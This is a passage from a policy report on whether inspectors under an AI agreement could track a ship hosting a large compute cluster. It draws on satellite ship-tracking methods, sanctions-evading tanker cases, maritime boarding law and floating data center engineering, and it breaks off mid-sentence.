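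In two images of Dakar from December 2025, the software matched 8 of the 10 ships whose identity AIS confirmed. It also matched one dark vessel across the two images using only size and position. This is close to what inspectors would need for a moored compute ship, but the result covers only one vessel in a fairly quiet anchorage over a few days.

Castro Traba and colleagues used two definitions of a correct match. The looser one counted a match as correct when the two detections had similar dimensions and nearly the same position, even if they were different ships. By that definition, more than 80% of the matches were correct in all but one pair of images. The stricter one required AIS to confirm that both detections were the same ship, and the proportion of correct matches fell as low as one in three. Ships of the same type often use the same anchorage, so one may take another's place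 between images. Only the stricter definition is useful for custody, because inspectors who confuse two ships have lost the one they were following.

Cloud and errors in the images' map coordinates also caused failures. In one cloudy pair of images from Port Said, the software initially matched none of the 30 ships confirmed by AIS, because the two images' coordinates did not line up. After the researchers turned off one of its checks, it matched 9.

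Processing images in orbit mainly saves time, because the satellite can send down a short list of positions instead of gigabytes of imagery. This can cut the delay from hours to minutes. That would greatly reduce the search area for a moving ship, but it matters little for a barge that stays in place.

### Global Fishing Watch as a working system

Global Fishing Watch shows how well a ship can be tracked over time with free data. It combines AIS messages with ship records from more than 40 registries and links the radio identities a ship has used. For example, the *Gabu Reefer* broadcast under three MMSI numbers between 2012 and 2023, but its IMO number connects all three. Software then searches the tracks for events that may interest an investigator. The table lists the rules for these events from Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats* and what each might reveal about a compute ship.

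| Event | Rule | Possible relevance to a compute ship |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering | average speed under 2 knots, at least 20 nautical miles from shore on average | the ship stays in one area |
| Encounter | two ships within 500 meters of each other for at least two hours | another vessel may be delivering supplies |
| Port visit | ship comes within 3 km of a known anchorage and stops, or goes silent there for over four hours | a long absence of visits would be unusual for a working cargo ship |

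All three rules need an AIS signal, and the encounter rule needs one from both ships. Global Fishing Watch also flags suspected AIS disabling using Welch and colleagues' rule, but its map of reception quality dates from 2017 to 2019. Satellite coverage has changed since then, so the map may no longer show correctly where a missing signal is suspicious.

Most of Global Fishing Watch's data is free to download, including the main events in AIS tracks, radar detections and detections in Sentinel-2 photographs. Users can view night-light detections on the map but cannot download them. *Data Availability* gives a delay of 72 hours for most of these datasets. In that time, a ship traveling at 10 knots could reach any point in an area of 5.6 million square kilometers. The IMCS Network, which connects fisheries enforcement agencies, points out that delay can hamper a patrol that needs a ship's current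 position but may not matter to investigators reconstructing its past movements.

A moored barge might take much longer to appear, because Global Fishing Watch maps fixed structures from six-month radar composites, and a barge would generally have to stay in place for more than three months to show up in one. The results take about another three months to reach its data download service, so a barge could finish a six-month training run at about the time it entered the downloadable data. Inspectors who wanted an earlier warning would have to search the individual images themselves.

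Skylight delivers radar detections faster. The average delay is four to six hours, and coverage includes most continental coastlines, according to *Source*, a Skylight help page on satellite radar. Skylight's software matches the detections in each image to nearby AIS positions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, according to *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023). Analysts then examine the detections that have no match.

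Both systems leave the final judgment to people. Global Fishing Watch calls its events "apparent" and advises users to inspect the tracks. Its system can also fail. Its *Platform and Data Updates* includes notices about missing encounters and an interruption in Sentinel-2 data, so an analyst who finds nothing on a given day should check whether the system was working.

### How tanker trackers identify ships

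Commercial tanker trackers often rely on people who know individual ships. TankerTrackers.com, a small company founded by three hobbyists, began cataloging ships on a large scale in 2018, when tankers calling at Iran started turning off their transponders. Co-founder Samir Madani said in FreightWaves' *Inside the high-stakes world of clandestine crude shipping* that the team recorded the appearance of every vessel that went to Iran and kept several images of each. Analysts compare dark tankers in new satellite images with this collection. The company has since photographed thousands of tankers and built its own visual search engine, according to Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*.

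Madani told FreightWaves that the company requires at least two pieces of evidence for a finding. To check whether a tanker has unloaded, for instance, analysts look for a change in the draught it reports by AIS and measure its shadow in satellite images. An emptier ship floats higher and casts a longer shadow. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a hull that rises 10 meters casts a shadow 10 meters longer, which is about three pixels in an image with 3-meter resolution.

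This approach works best for ships that analysts have photographed before. A cargo ship converted into a compute ship might match an old image if the shipyard left most of the deck unchanged. A newly built barge would have no earlier image, so analysts could follow it from its first detection but might not learn who owned it.

### Registers, port records and crew posts

Once analysts have a ship's name or IMO number, they can look up its history in public records. The website Equasis lists a ship's inspections, former names and flags, and the classification societies that have certified its condition. The IMO's database gives details from flag states, and a group of large insurers lets the public check whether its members cover a ship.

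In *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet*, Woon and Ong (2025) tested these sources on tankers near Singapore and Malaysia. Student researchers searched for ships under seven high-risk flags and checked the ships' insurance and inspection records. The search took several days and produced 22 suspects. Seasearcher, a paid service from Lloyd's List Intelligence, gave 17 of them its highest risk rating. One suspect, the *Lotus River*, seemed to be permanently docked at an Indonesian shipyard and doing nothing illegal.

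Some of the records were also wrong or out of date. Equasis still listed one tanker under an old name, although the ship had since been renamed twice. Free tracking sites showed another tanker sailing three years after shipbreakers had scrapped it. An analyst at Lloyd's List Intelligence explained that a different ship was broadcasting the scrapped tanker's IMO number.

Missing ownership information is too common to identify a compute ship. In Seasearcher data, 825 tankers over 13 years old passed through the area in three months, and 216 of them (26%) had no known beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately profits from the ship. A compute ship could also have a respectable owner and full insurance. Registers would be more useful for tracing who bought a suspicious ship, which shipyard converted it and what other ships the owner has.

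Port records can show when a ship arrived, what it declared and who arranged its visit. Scientific American also mentions port agents, ship brokers and lists of vessels waiting to load as sources of information about tankers. These sources exist because tankers regularly load and deliver cargo. A compute ship might leave such records only when it was fitted out or took on supplies.

Photographs that crew members or ship enthusiasts post online can help identify a ship, because they often show the name on the hull, which satellites rarely capture. A picture of the deck might also show unusual equipment. But such posts depend on luck, and the operator of a secret ship would probably forbid them, so inspectors could conclude little from their absence.

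People are still important even where software does much of the searching. A satellite analyst told Woon and Ong that AI tools find fewer ship-to-ship transfers on average than a trained person does. Woon and Ong also found that identifying a ship in a satellite image by name took extra work, which most tracking services did not do for them. One service, Seasearcher, had no satellite images, so it could not locate a tanker whose transponder was off.

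### What governments probably add

Governments have sources that the public does not, but they rarely explain how well these work. For example, officials did not disclose how they had found an oil tanker that United States forces seized off Venezuela, according to Scientific American. The table separates what is publicly known about such sources from what one can reasonably infer about a search for a compute ship.

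| Source | Public knowledge | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range identification and tracking (LRIT) | Most large ships on international voyages must regularly report their position by satellite to a data center that their flag state chooses. | It would help with commercial ships, but a state hiding its own ship could withhold or falsify the reports. |
| Coastal radar, patrol boats and aircraft | Many coastal states use them. | They could watch a barge near shore almost continuously, but only small parts of the open ocean. |
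| Military imaging and radio-signal satellites | The United States and several other countries operate them. | They probably observe a chosen ship more often and in more detail than commercial satellites do. |
| Underwater microphones | The United States Navy has used seabed arrays since the Cold War. | They might help to follow a ship by its engine noise, but their current coverage is secret. |
| Informants and intercepted messages | Intelligence agencies collect both. | They could reveal what a ship carries, which images alone rarely can. |

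Governments can also share what they already know about ships. Woon and Ong describe a database in which Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands exchange information on ships that change flags repeatedly or break sanctions. Members of an AI agreement could do the same for suspicious barges and cargo ships. They would probably be less willing to share secret satellite images or intercepted messages, which could reveal how they were collected. An inspecting body might therefore receive only a position and a request to look there, and would have to gather its own evidence by using commercial satellites or boarding the ship.

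## How sanctions-evading tankers were found and boarded

Oil tankers that evade sanctions provide the best evidence on how long a large ship can hide from people looking for it. Their operators make money as long as they avoid enforcement, which they do with AIS gaps, false positions and borrowed identities. Governments and commercial trackers search for many of these tankers by name.

### How many ships are in the shadow fleet

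These tankers belong to the shadow fleet, ships with obscure ownership, flags or insurance that carry sanctioned oil. The term has no official definition, as the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) points out, so each analyst relies on a list of typical features. The ship-tracking platform MarineTraffic counted 2,793 such vessels in April 2026, according to Avcioglu's *Shadow fleet contracts in April, but oil flows remain high* (2026).

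Of the 24 vessels MarineTraffic added to its shadow fleet list in April, 11 lacked insurance from the International Group of P&I Clubs, the main association of ship insurers. Eight had no known safety manager, eight had no certificate from a major classification society, and three had taken part in hidden transfers at sea. Most of these criteria concern a ship's paperwork, so a ship can count as part of the shadow fleet while broadcasting its true position every day.

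Other counts differ widely. The tracking company Windward counts 2,108 vessels (Gidron, 2026, *Q1 2026 Risk Report*). Broekhuizen, in *Sanctions Drive Growth of a Parallel Shipping Economy*, put the fleet at 1,000 to 1,500 tankers in August 2026, up to 20% of all tankers in some size classes. Lin (2025), in *Shadow fleet expands to maintain sanctioned oil flows*, has the clearest definition: tankers in illicit trades that can carry more than 27,000 tons. S&P Global data showed 978 of them in September 2025, with 18.5% of the world's tanker capacity. For large tankers, Broekhuizen's range is probably the most useful, because it leaves out other kinds of ship and fits the S&P figure.

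### The *Bella 1*, renamed *Marinera*

The *Bella 1* was a crude oil carrier of the largest common class, with room for about 2 million barrels. The United States says the ship had carried Venezuelan and Iranian oil in breach of sanctions since at least 2023, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026). McLaughlin (2026) notes in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding* that the United States sanctioned the ship itself in mid-2024, so the government had identified it by then.

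*What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses AIS data to reconstruct the tanker's movements in 2025. The ship's signal disappeared off Sri Lanka on March 24 and reappeared in Iran's exclusive economic zone on July 1, 99 days later. Over the next four and a half months, the data contained 379 signs of meetings with other ships and 17 more gaps.

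CSIS treats the gaps as deliberate, although some may have had technical causes. It acknowledges that only satellite images could confirm a transfer of oil. According to The Maritime Executive's *Master of Shadow Fleet Tanker Pleads Guilty to Not Obeying USCG Orders*, American prosecutors later said the master, who took command in September 2025, had sailed with the transponder off and concealed the ship's name while transferring Iranian oil to another vessel.

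The 99-day silence is more than half of the six months that a compute ship would need. But CSIS used only AIS, so governments or satellite analysts may still have known where the tanker was. In late 2025 the empty tanker crossed the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, bound for Venezuela, and the United States tried to stop it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 | A Russian company, Burevestmarin, buys the ship, according to its later claim in court |
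| December 20 | The U.S. Coast Guard tries to board the ship in the Caribbean, and it flees into the Atlantic |
| December 30 | The ship reappears on AIS near the Azores as the *Marinera*, with a new MMSI, and its crew paints a Russian flag on the hull |
| December 31 | Russia asks the United States to end the pursuit |
| January 1, 2026 | By this date, the ship is on the Russian register |
| January 7 | American forces seize the ship between Iceland and Scotland |

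The *Bella 1*'s new name and number did not hide it, because a Coast Guard cutter, the *Munro*, was chasing it. A change of identity helps only if pursuers have lost sight of the ship and must recognize it again. The tanker had sailed for about 18 months after coming under sanctions, and in 2025 alone it passed through the exclusive economic zones of 32 countries. The United States later sold it for $9.1 million, and it reportedly reached a scrapyard in Bangladesh on November 4, 2026. By then it was called the *Era*, its ninth identity.

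### A tanker that claimed to be off Guyana

In December 2025, American forces seized another large tanker off Venezuela. An analyst at the data company Kpler told Scientific American that in late October the ship's transponder had placed it off Guyana, while satellite images showed it near Venezuela. The seizure came one to two months after the false broadcasts, but the analyst did not say how soon anyone noticed the mismatch.

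In 2022, three years before the seizure, the United States put this tanker under sanctions for alleged smuggling. Its false position could hide a visit to Venezuelan waters, but officials had long known about the ship and the allegations against it. The ship was also reportedly flying Guyana's flag, which the Guyanese government said it had not authorized.

### The *New Konk*

The *New Konk*, a small, old tanker, hid its identity as well as its position. It took oil from supply ships at sea for delivery to North Korea. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* follows it from 2019. A photograph from June of that year, showing it transferring oil to another vessel, the *Vifine*, drew the attention of the United Nations experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. The two ships' owners had the same address in Hong Kong.

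In October 2019 the *New Konk* stopped broadcasting its own IMO number and MMSI. In August 2020 it was using an MMSI that the *Mouson 328*, another ship in the North Korean fleet, had replaced with a new one. The United Nations experts matched a satellite image of the supposed *Mouson 328* to the *New Konk* by its size and shape, at least ten months after the *New Konk* had dropped its own numbers.

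The ship then entered a Chinese shipyard in late 2020 with a red deck and left with a green one, the new name *F.Lonline*, and a different MMSI. Its hull dimensions stayed the same, and researchers still recognized it in later images.

In April 2023 the tanker's AIS signal disappeared in the East China Sea and reappeared ten days later off southern China. Satellite images showed that the ship had not left Sansha Bay, on China's east coast. On July 3 another image showed it transferring oil to the *Chang Hae 2*, which took the oil to the North Korean port of Nampo. The Conversation does not report how long after the voyage the researchers worked this out, so its account shows that archived images can expose a false track, but not that anyone could have followed the ship at the time.

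The *New Konk* kept trading for about four years after the 2019 photograph, and for nearly three after it broadcast as the *Mouson 328*. A breakdown in the second half of 2023 ended its trading and left it moored in North Korean waters. In June 2025 its IMO number reappeared in the South China Sea, almost certainly broadcast by a different ship.

### The *Midag*

In a case from the second half of 2026, the ship did almost nothing to hide its position. In May, the Panama-flagged tanker *Midas* loaded at the Russian oil terminal of Kozmino. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) cites AIS data showing that the ship's reported draught rose from 6 to 14.7 meters while it was there, a sign that it had taken on cargo. On May 19 the United States sanctioned it for carrying Iranian oil earlier in the year.

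The tanker was renamed *Midag* in July, and a commercial ship database listed its Zimbabwean flag as false from the same month. For 98 days, from July 16 to October 22, it stayed almost continuously off the south coast of Sri Lanka, visible to anyone with AIS data. Its IMO number linked the old name to the new one, so it could be identified by looking up that number.

European Union forces boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean on November 13, nearly six months after the American sanctions and about four months after its name change. They confirmed that its flag was false and let the ship sail on. Two days later it was north of Algeria, heading west.

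### Known ships that kept sailing

The *Boracay* is an even clearer example of a tanker that authorities identified but did not stop. It joined the shadow fleet in November 2022 and has since used five names and claimed seven flags, according to The Maritime Executive's *Suspicious Shadow Tanker is Again Being Investigated, This Time by France* (2025). Britain sanctioned it in October 2024. Estonia held it for 15 days in 2025 and recorded 40 deficiencies. France detained it that September.

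France released the tanker within a week. French military sources said 10 to 15 shadow-fleet vessels passed the French coast every day, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shadow Tanker is Back Underway Having Again Eluded Authorities* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron argued that even short detentions could hurt the business, because a delayed tanker loses money.

The table shows how long seven tankers sailed between a government's first reported sanctions against them and their first reported boarding or detention. Three of the cases, all from 2026, are not described above. French forces stopped the *Deyna* in the Mediterranean in March, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Navy Stops Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tanker Sailing Under False Flag* (2026). British forces boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in June, according to Morgan's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British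 Enforcement* (2026). European Union forces boarded the *Soufia 1* off Oman in December, and The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean* reports that the tanker was empty and had no flag.

| Tanker | Under sanctions from | Boarded or detained | Interval | First outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker seized off Venezuela | 2022 | December 2025 | about 3 years | seized |
| *Soufia 1* | December 2024 | December 2026 | nearly 2 years | sailed on |
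| *Bella 1* | mid-2024 | January 2026 | about 18 months | seized, sold for scrap |
| *Deyna* | January 2025 | March 2026 | 14 months | escorted to an anchorage |
| *Smyrtos* | October 2025 | June 2026 | 8 months | held at anchor |
| *Boracay* | October 2024 | April 2025 | 6 months | released after 15 days |
| *Midag* | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 months | sailed on |

A sanctions listing names the ship, so at least one government had identified each ship by the date it was listed. The median interval is 14 months. These seven ships show that a tanker can keep working long after governments know its name, IMO number and trade, although they all made the news and are not a representative sample.

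Sanctioned tankers can therefore avoid punishment much more easily than identification. A tanker that operates openly for a year after being sanctioned is evidence of weak enforcement, and counting that year as time in hiding would exaggerate how well large ships can hide. There is less evidence on how long ships stay hidden, because for most of these ships no public source gives both the date the deception began and the date somebody first saw through it. The *New Konk* has the most nearly complete record, with at least ten months under false identities before anyone matched it to one of them.

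### Ships that nobody caught

The published cases include only ships that somebody found. Suppose 100 tankers try to hide, and analysts identify 80 of them within a year and never find the other 20. Someone reading the cases would see 80 tankers, all identified within a year, and no sign of the other 20, and might conclude that hiding always fails.

Counts of the shadow fleet have the same weakness, because analysts can only count ships they have noticed. The 24 vessels that MarineTraffic added in April 2026 may have been trading illegally for months before it classified them. The Conversation estimates North Korea's fleet at up to 750 vessels and says nobody will ever know the exact number.

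Analysts can partly check whether they have missed any tankers by comparing a country's estimated oil exports with the cargoes of the tankers they know about. If a large group of tankers had escaped notice, some of the oil would have no known carrier. The check is rough because importers may disguise where their oil comes from, and it would miss a few ships carrying small amounts.

Tankers also have to keep returning to a limited number of terminals and transfer areas, which analysts can watch, so success in tracking them is weaker evidence that analysts could track a ship without cargo.

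### Who may board a ship on the high seas

Much of the delay between identifying a tanker and stopping it comes from the law of the sea. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only a ship's flag state has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

The main exception is the right of visit in Article 110. Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, in *Interceptions in the high seas*, list the five grounds on which a warship may board a foreign ship without its flag state's consent. The warship must have reasonable grounds to suspect one of the following:

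- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorized broadcasting, in certain cases
- that the ship has no nationality
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship

Breaking another country's sanctions is not a listed ground for boarding a foreign ship, so navies that want to stop a tanker look for a fault in its registration. A ship that falsely claims a flag has no nationality unless some other state has registered it. Under Article 92, a ship that sails under two flags and switches between them for convenience can also lose the protection of both. False flags are common. Windward found 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026, when the IMO's database listed 580 falsely flagged ships, according to PortNews' *Windward finds 22 fraudulent ship registries as false-flag fleet hits 580* (2026).

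A flag state's decision can determine whether a ship is detained or released. Estonia detained the *Boracay*, then called the *Kiwala*, because Djibouti's registry said it had canceled the ship's registration. Djibouti then told the Estonian foreign ministry that it would accept the ship until May 7, and Estonia released it.

Cameroon removed the *Smyrtos* and about 35 other vessels from its register in June 2026, after pressure from European governments, and British marines boarded the *Smyrtos* the same month. Morgan gives Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as the legal basis, but also places the ship in British territorial waters. The right of visit under Article 110 applies only outside territorial waters, so if he is right about the location, Britain would have needed to rely on its powers as a coastal state.

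### Consent, the Security Council and immunity

A flag state can also allow another country to board its ship. Panama authorized the American boarding of the tanker *Centuries* on December 20, 2025, according to the Lowy Institute. With this consent, the boarding country doesn't need to prove that the ship is stateless. States can consent in advance by treaty.

The United Nations Security Council can also authorize boardings, but it has used this power cautiously. In Resolution 2375 of 2017, it called on states to inspect ships on the high seas suspected of carrying banned North Korean cargo, but only with the flag state's consent. Each of the five permanent members, including Russia, China and the United States, can veto a stronger resolution.

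Warships and some government ships have much stronger protection than merchant ships. Article 95 of the convention gives warships complete immunity on the high seas from the jurisdiction of any state except their own. Article 96 extends this to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only on non-commercial government service. Article 110 excludes both groups from the right of visit, so a foreign navy may not board them even on a well-founded suspicion.

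None of these tankers qualified for the immunity given to government ships, because they were carrying commercial cargo or sailing to collect it. The Russian flag could give the *Marinera* the ordinary protection of a flag state, but neither the flag nor the submarine that Russia reportedly sent as an escort made the tanker a government ship. A naval auxiliary carrying an undeclared compute cluster would have that immunity.

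### What a navy may do after boarding

Lawyers disagree about what a boarding party may do after it confirms that a ship is stateless. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two theories. Under one, any state may apply its own laws to a stateless ship. Under the other, a state needs a connection to the ship, such as the nationality of its crew or owner. The convention permits boarding and checking but does not mention seizure.

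This disagreement helps explain why the *Midag* and the *Soufia 1* sailed on. The European Union's Mediterranean mission had boarded six ships since May 2026 to check their flags, and its orders for shadow-fleet tankers are mainly to monitor them, collect information and verify their nationality. Legal experts told The Insider that a government detaining a tanker must also decide who pays to maintain it and what happens to its cargo and crew. France and Belgium each released a tanker in early 2026 after a fine was paid.

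Britain and the United States take the broader view. The British defense secretary said a country may intercept a stateless vessel and subject it to its own law. European governments are also getting tougher. They had seized more than a dozen such tankers in 2026 by early December, according to a Reuters count cited in Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026).

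### Was the seizure of the *Marinera* lawful?

The main question in this dispute is whether the *Marinera* was stateless when American forces boarded it on January 7. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues argue that it was not, because it was on the Russian register by January 1 and Russia repeatedly claimed it. They accept that it may have been stateless for a few days before that. McLaughlin also concludes that the seizure is hard to defend on the public evidence.

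Supporters of the seizure reply that a ship should not be able to escape by changing its flag during a chase. Article 92 bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage, "save in the case of a real transfer of ownership or change of registry." CSIS thinks the Russian registration probably violated this rule, partly because Russia registered the ship without inspecting it. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues answer that the exception allows a change of registry. The United States itself reflagged a Kuwaiti vessel at sea in the Gulf of Oman in 1987, according to RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent*.

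Another possible reply is that the registration lacked the "genuine link" that the convention requires between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* and *Virginia G* cases that other states may not refuse to recognize a ship's flag on the grounds that the flag state exercises little control over it.

Critics also reject two other possible justifications. American sanctions are domestic law and do not give the United States jurisdiction over foreign ships on the high seas. The right of hot pursuit does not apply either, because a pursuit must begin in the pursuing state's own waters, and this one probably began in the exclusive economic zone of Antigua and Barbuda.

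On the public facts, the objections seem stronger than the replies, because the right to board under Article 110 depends on whether the navy had reasonable grounds to think the ship stateless when it boarded. The best argument for the seizure is that the ship apparently had no valid flag when the Coast Guard first ordered it to stop. RUSI says the law on changing flags during a pursuit seems untested, so a court could still accept that argument. McLaughlin adds that Washington may have had information it did not publish. He also thinks Britain's willingness to help suggests there may be at least an arguable legal basis.

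The criminal case might have tested the question. In *U.S. DOJ Criminally Charges Captain of M/T Bella 1*, the law firm Chalos & Co expected the master to challenge the claim that his ship was stateless, but he pleaded guilty in June 2026 to disobeying the order to stop. Burevestmarin went to court in October to contest the ship's forfeiture and sale. If the company really bought the tanker on December 17, the exception for a transfer of ownership might also apply, but the United States refuses to recognize that purchase.

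The objections are much weaker for tankers that no state claimed. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues accept that the *M Sophia*, which American forces seized at about the same time, was arguably stateless. The IFHV, a German institute for humanitarian law, treats the tanker seizures as law enforcement under Article 110 and regards "piracy", the term some critics have used, as a political label.

### From false flags to the Russian flag

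Tanker operators have responded to the boardings by looking for a flag that navies will respect. *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (The Insider, 2026) cites research showing that Russia added 107 shadow-fleet tankers to its register between January 2025 and June 2026. Most were already under sanctions. About 60 tankers moved to the Russian flag from fraudulent registries in the first half of 2026.

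This change makes the tankers easier to identify, because they now have a genuine registration and a state that openly claims them, but it also removes the most common legal ground for boarding them. Russian warships have begun to escort some shadow-fleet vessels through the English Channel and the Baltic Sea, according to the Atlantic Council. An escort draws attention to a tanker, but it also raises the risk that a boarding would turn into a military confrontation.

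## What a ship needs to run a large AI cluster

Sanctions-evading tankers are common, but there is no public record of a ship carrying a large AI cluster. No large floating data center was operating in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world's first large floating data center* (2026). Commercial developers' plans still show roughly how much space, power, cooling water and labor a compute ship would need.

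### Floating data centers in late 2026

The table lists the main projects by how far they have progressed.

| Project | Computing power | Stage | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus barge | 6.5 MW | operating since 2021 | river port at Stockton, California |
| Keppel | 25 MW | under construction, due in 2028 | shore of Singapore |
| Samsung Heavy Industries, Texas | two units of 50 MW | basic design nearly finished, no construction order | riverbank |
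| Samsung Heavy Industries, larger design | 200 MW | approval in principle | none announced |
| Hanwha Ocean | 60 MW | approval in principle | none announced |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | approval in principle | barge at a jetty |
| MOL and Kinetics | 20–73 MW | memorandum signed in 2025, operation planned for 2027 | mainly in port |
| Aikido | 10–12 MW per platform | 100 kW trial planned, commercial use targeted for 2028 | offshore wind platform |

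The Stockton barge is the only one of these that has operated for several years. Marine Link's *Floating Data Centers* (2026) gives its capacity as 10–12 MW, but DCD's *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale at $45m* gives 6.5 MW. DCD's figure is more credible because it fits the sales listing, in which tenants leased 5.58 MW, or 86% of the total. Nautilus put the barge on the market in November 2024, and Baxtel's directory page *Nautilus Stockton* still listed it as operational two years later.

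Keppel's project is the next most advanced. Construction began in early 2026, and a large cloud company has agreed to use the data center, according to w.media's *Singapore's floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026).

Most of the other projects have only an approval in principle, which means that a classification society sees no fundamental obstacle in the concept. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) gave one to a 100 MW power barge after reviewing the basic concept, a simplified electrical diagram and the barge's stability, according to PortNews' *HD KSOE wins ABS approval for 100-MW power barge*. The builder still had to do the detailed engineering. An approval in principle also does not mean that anyone has ordered the vessel or will pay for it.

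Samsung's 50 MW design has gone somewhat further than the 200 MW design, which received only approval in principle. In August 2026, ABS (2026) agreed to review the 50 MW design against the full rules for ships. Samsung has an engineering contract with Mousterian, the Texas developer that would operate the two units, but Samsung will get a construction order only if Mousterian signs a lease with a tenant, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*.

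The Japanese shipping company MOL and the Turkish-owned power company Kinetics are planning the closest thing to a compute ship. They want to convert an existing 120-meter vessel and draw electricity from a second ship alongside. Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform* reports that the converted ship might even operate while under way. The conversion would take about a year. Samsung gives a similar time for building a new floating data center, so a compute ship would probably spend many months in a shipyard before going to sea.

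In 2023, Del Complex, which appears to have been an art project that presented itself as a company, announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. This well-known proposal described barges that would each carry more than 10,000 H100s in international waters, beyond the reach of national AI rules. TechRadar's *Remember the doomed AI nation ship?* calls it a failed attempt to build a floating "AI nation", but it was probably never a real project, and there is no public sign that anyone built or ordered a barge.

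### Racks, decks and hull

A data center holds its chips in racks, steel cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. The number of racks needed depends mainly on how much power each can take. The racks at Stockton take about 55 kW, while the newest racks for AI chips take about 120 kW and weigh roughly 1.5 metric tons. The table is based on an assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a round figure within the range given earlier, and uses the weight of the newest racks for both kinds of rack.

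| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Racks at 55 kW | about 180 | about 1,800 |
| Racks at 120 kW | about 80 | about 830 |
| Weight of racks | 125–270 tons | 1,250–2,700 tons |
| Floor area at Stockton's ratio | 2,900 m² | 29,000 m² |

Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) estimates that a site in New York State has 130,000 H100-equivalents running on 100 MW of electricity for computing. A ship with the same chips could therefore carry 30% more computing capacity than the table shows.

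Floor area is a tighter constraint than weight. A cargo ship 100 meters long can usually carry several thousand tons, so 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up only a small part of its capacity, even at the heavier estimate. The Stockton barge has 1,858 square meters of floor for 6.5 MW, or 286 square meters per megawatt. At that ratio, 10 MW would fill about one and a half decks of a hull 100 meters long and 20 meters wide.

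Denser racks would save much of this space. The MOL ship is 21.2 meters wide, according to inforMARE's *MOL and Kinetics will build the world's first floating data center* (2025), so one full deck could cover at most about 2,500 square meters. Four such decks would provide about 140 square meters per megawatt at the planned maximum of 73 MW, half of what Stockton uses.

But the MOL ship would not have to house its main power plant. Mike Complita, whose firm Elliott Bay Design Group helped design the Stockton barge, told Marine Link that generators, fuel, exhaust systems and backup equipment can take up more room than the data center itself. If they took up the same amount of room as the data center, a self-powered 100 MW ship would need about 58,000 square meters at Stockton's ratio. That is close to the 54,000 square meters of floor that MOL gives for a large car carrier (Maruccia, *Hitachi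 and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*). A 10 MW cluster could therefore fit in a fairly small cargo ship, while a 100 MW cluster would probably need a hull about 200 meters long, or several barges.

### Shore cable, engines, fuel cells or reactors

The simplest source of power is a cable from land. The Stockton barge uses one, and Samsung's Texas units would connect to the local grid. A barge powered this way needs fuel only for emergency generators, and most of the electrical equipment can stay ashore. Keppel's project will use 9,870 square meters of land for substations, diesel tanks and offices, more than the 7,580 square meters of water its data center will occupy. But a cable keeps the barge near the coast and in one place.

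Away from shore, diesel or gas engines are the most proven power source. Karpowership, part of the same group as Kinetics, has 45 floating power plants, according to *Seatrium, Karpowership to develop floating power, digital infrastructure solutions in Singapore* (Goh, 2026). Its ships each generated between 30 and 470 MW in 2025. The largest cruise ships also have generators that total nearly 100 MW, mostly for propulsion. Generating 100 MW on a ship is therefore established engineering, although few ships do it.

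An AI cluster is hard to run on a small power system because the cluster's power use can change suddenly. During training, thousands of chips calculate, pause to exchange results, and start again together. Meta reported that its Llama 3 cluster's power use could swing by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A national grid can usually absorb such a swing, but on a ship it could be a large share of the engines' output. The ship would probably need batteries to smooth the load, or software that keeps the chips busy during pauses.

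A ship could also generate power with solid oxide fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Samsung's 50 MW design can do this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*. At 55% efficiency, the cells would use about 32 tons of liquefied natural gas a day to produce 10 MW, compared with 42 tons of diesel in engines. But the gas is much less dense, so a day's supply would take up about 71 cubic meters, compared with 50 for the diesel, and it needs heavily insulated tanks. Batteries would also be even more important, because solid oxide cells respond slowly to changes in demand.

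A nuclear reactor would remove the need for regular fuel deliveries. *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers* (Blum, 2026) reports that nuclear ships refuel only every two or three years. But the world has only one floating nuclear power plant, Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, which can generate about 70 MW and has supplied an Arctic town since 2020. The American startup Bluecore Energy plans barges with 10 MW reactors, but they are at least a few years away. For now, only a government with its own marine reactors could realistically consider this option.

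Wind and waves are less suitable for a cluster that has to run continuously. Aikido's platform would combine a 15–18 MW turbine with 10–12 MW of computing, according to Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*. Even at a good offshore site, a turbine averages only about half its maximum output, which would be 7.5–9 MW here. That is less than the computers need at full load, and batteries could cover only short calms. The Scottish company Mocean Energy plans wave and solar units of 0.5 to 1 MW each, according to *Offshore*, so a 10 MW cluster would need at least ten.

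### How much fuel six months takes

The daily fuel use of a ship's generators is:

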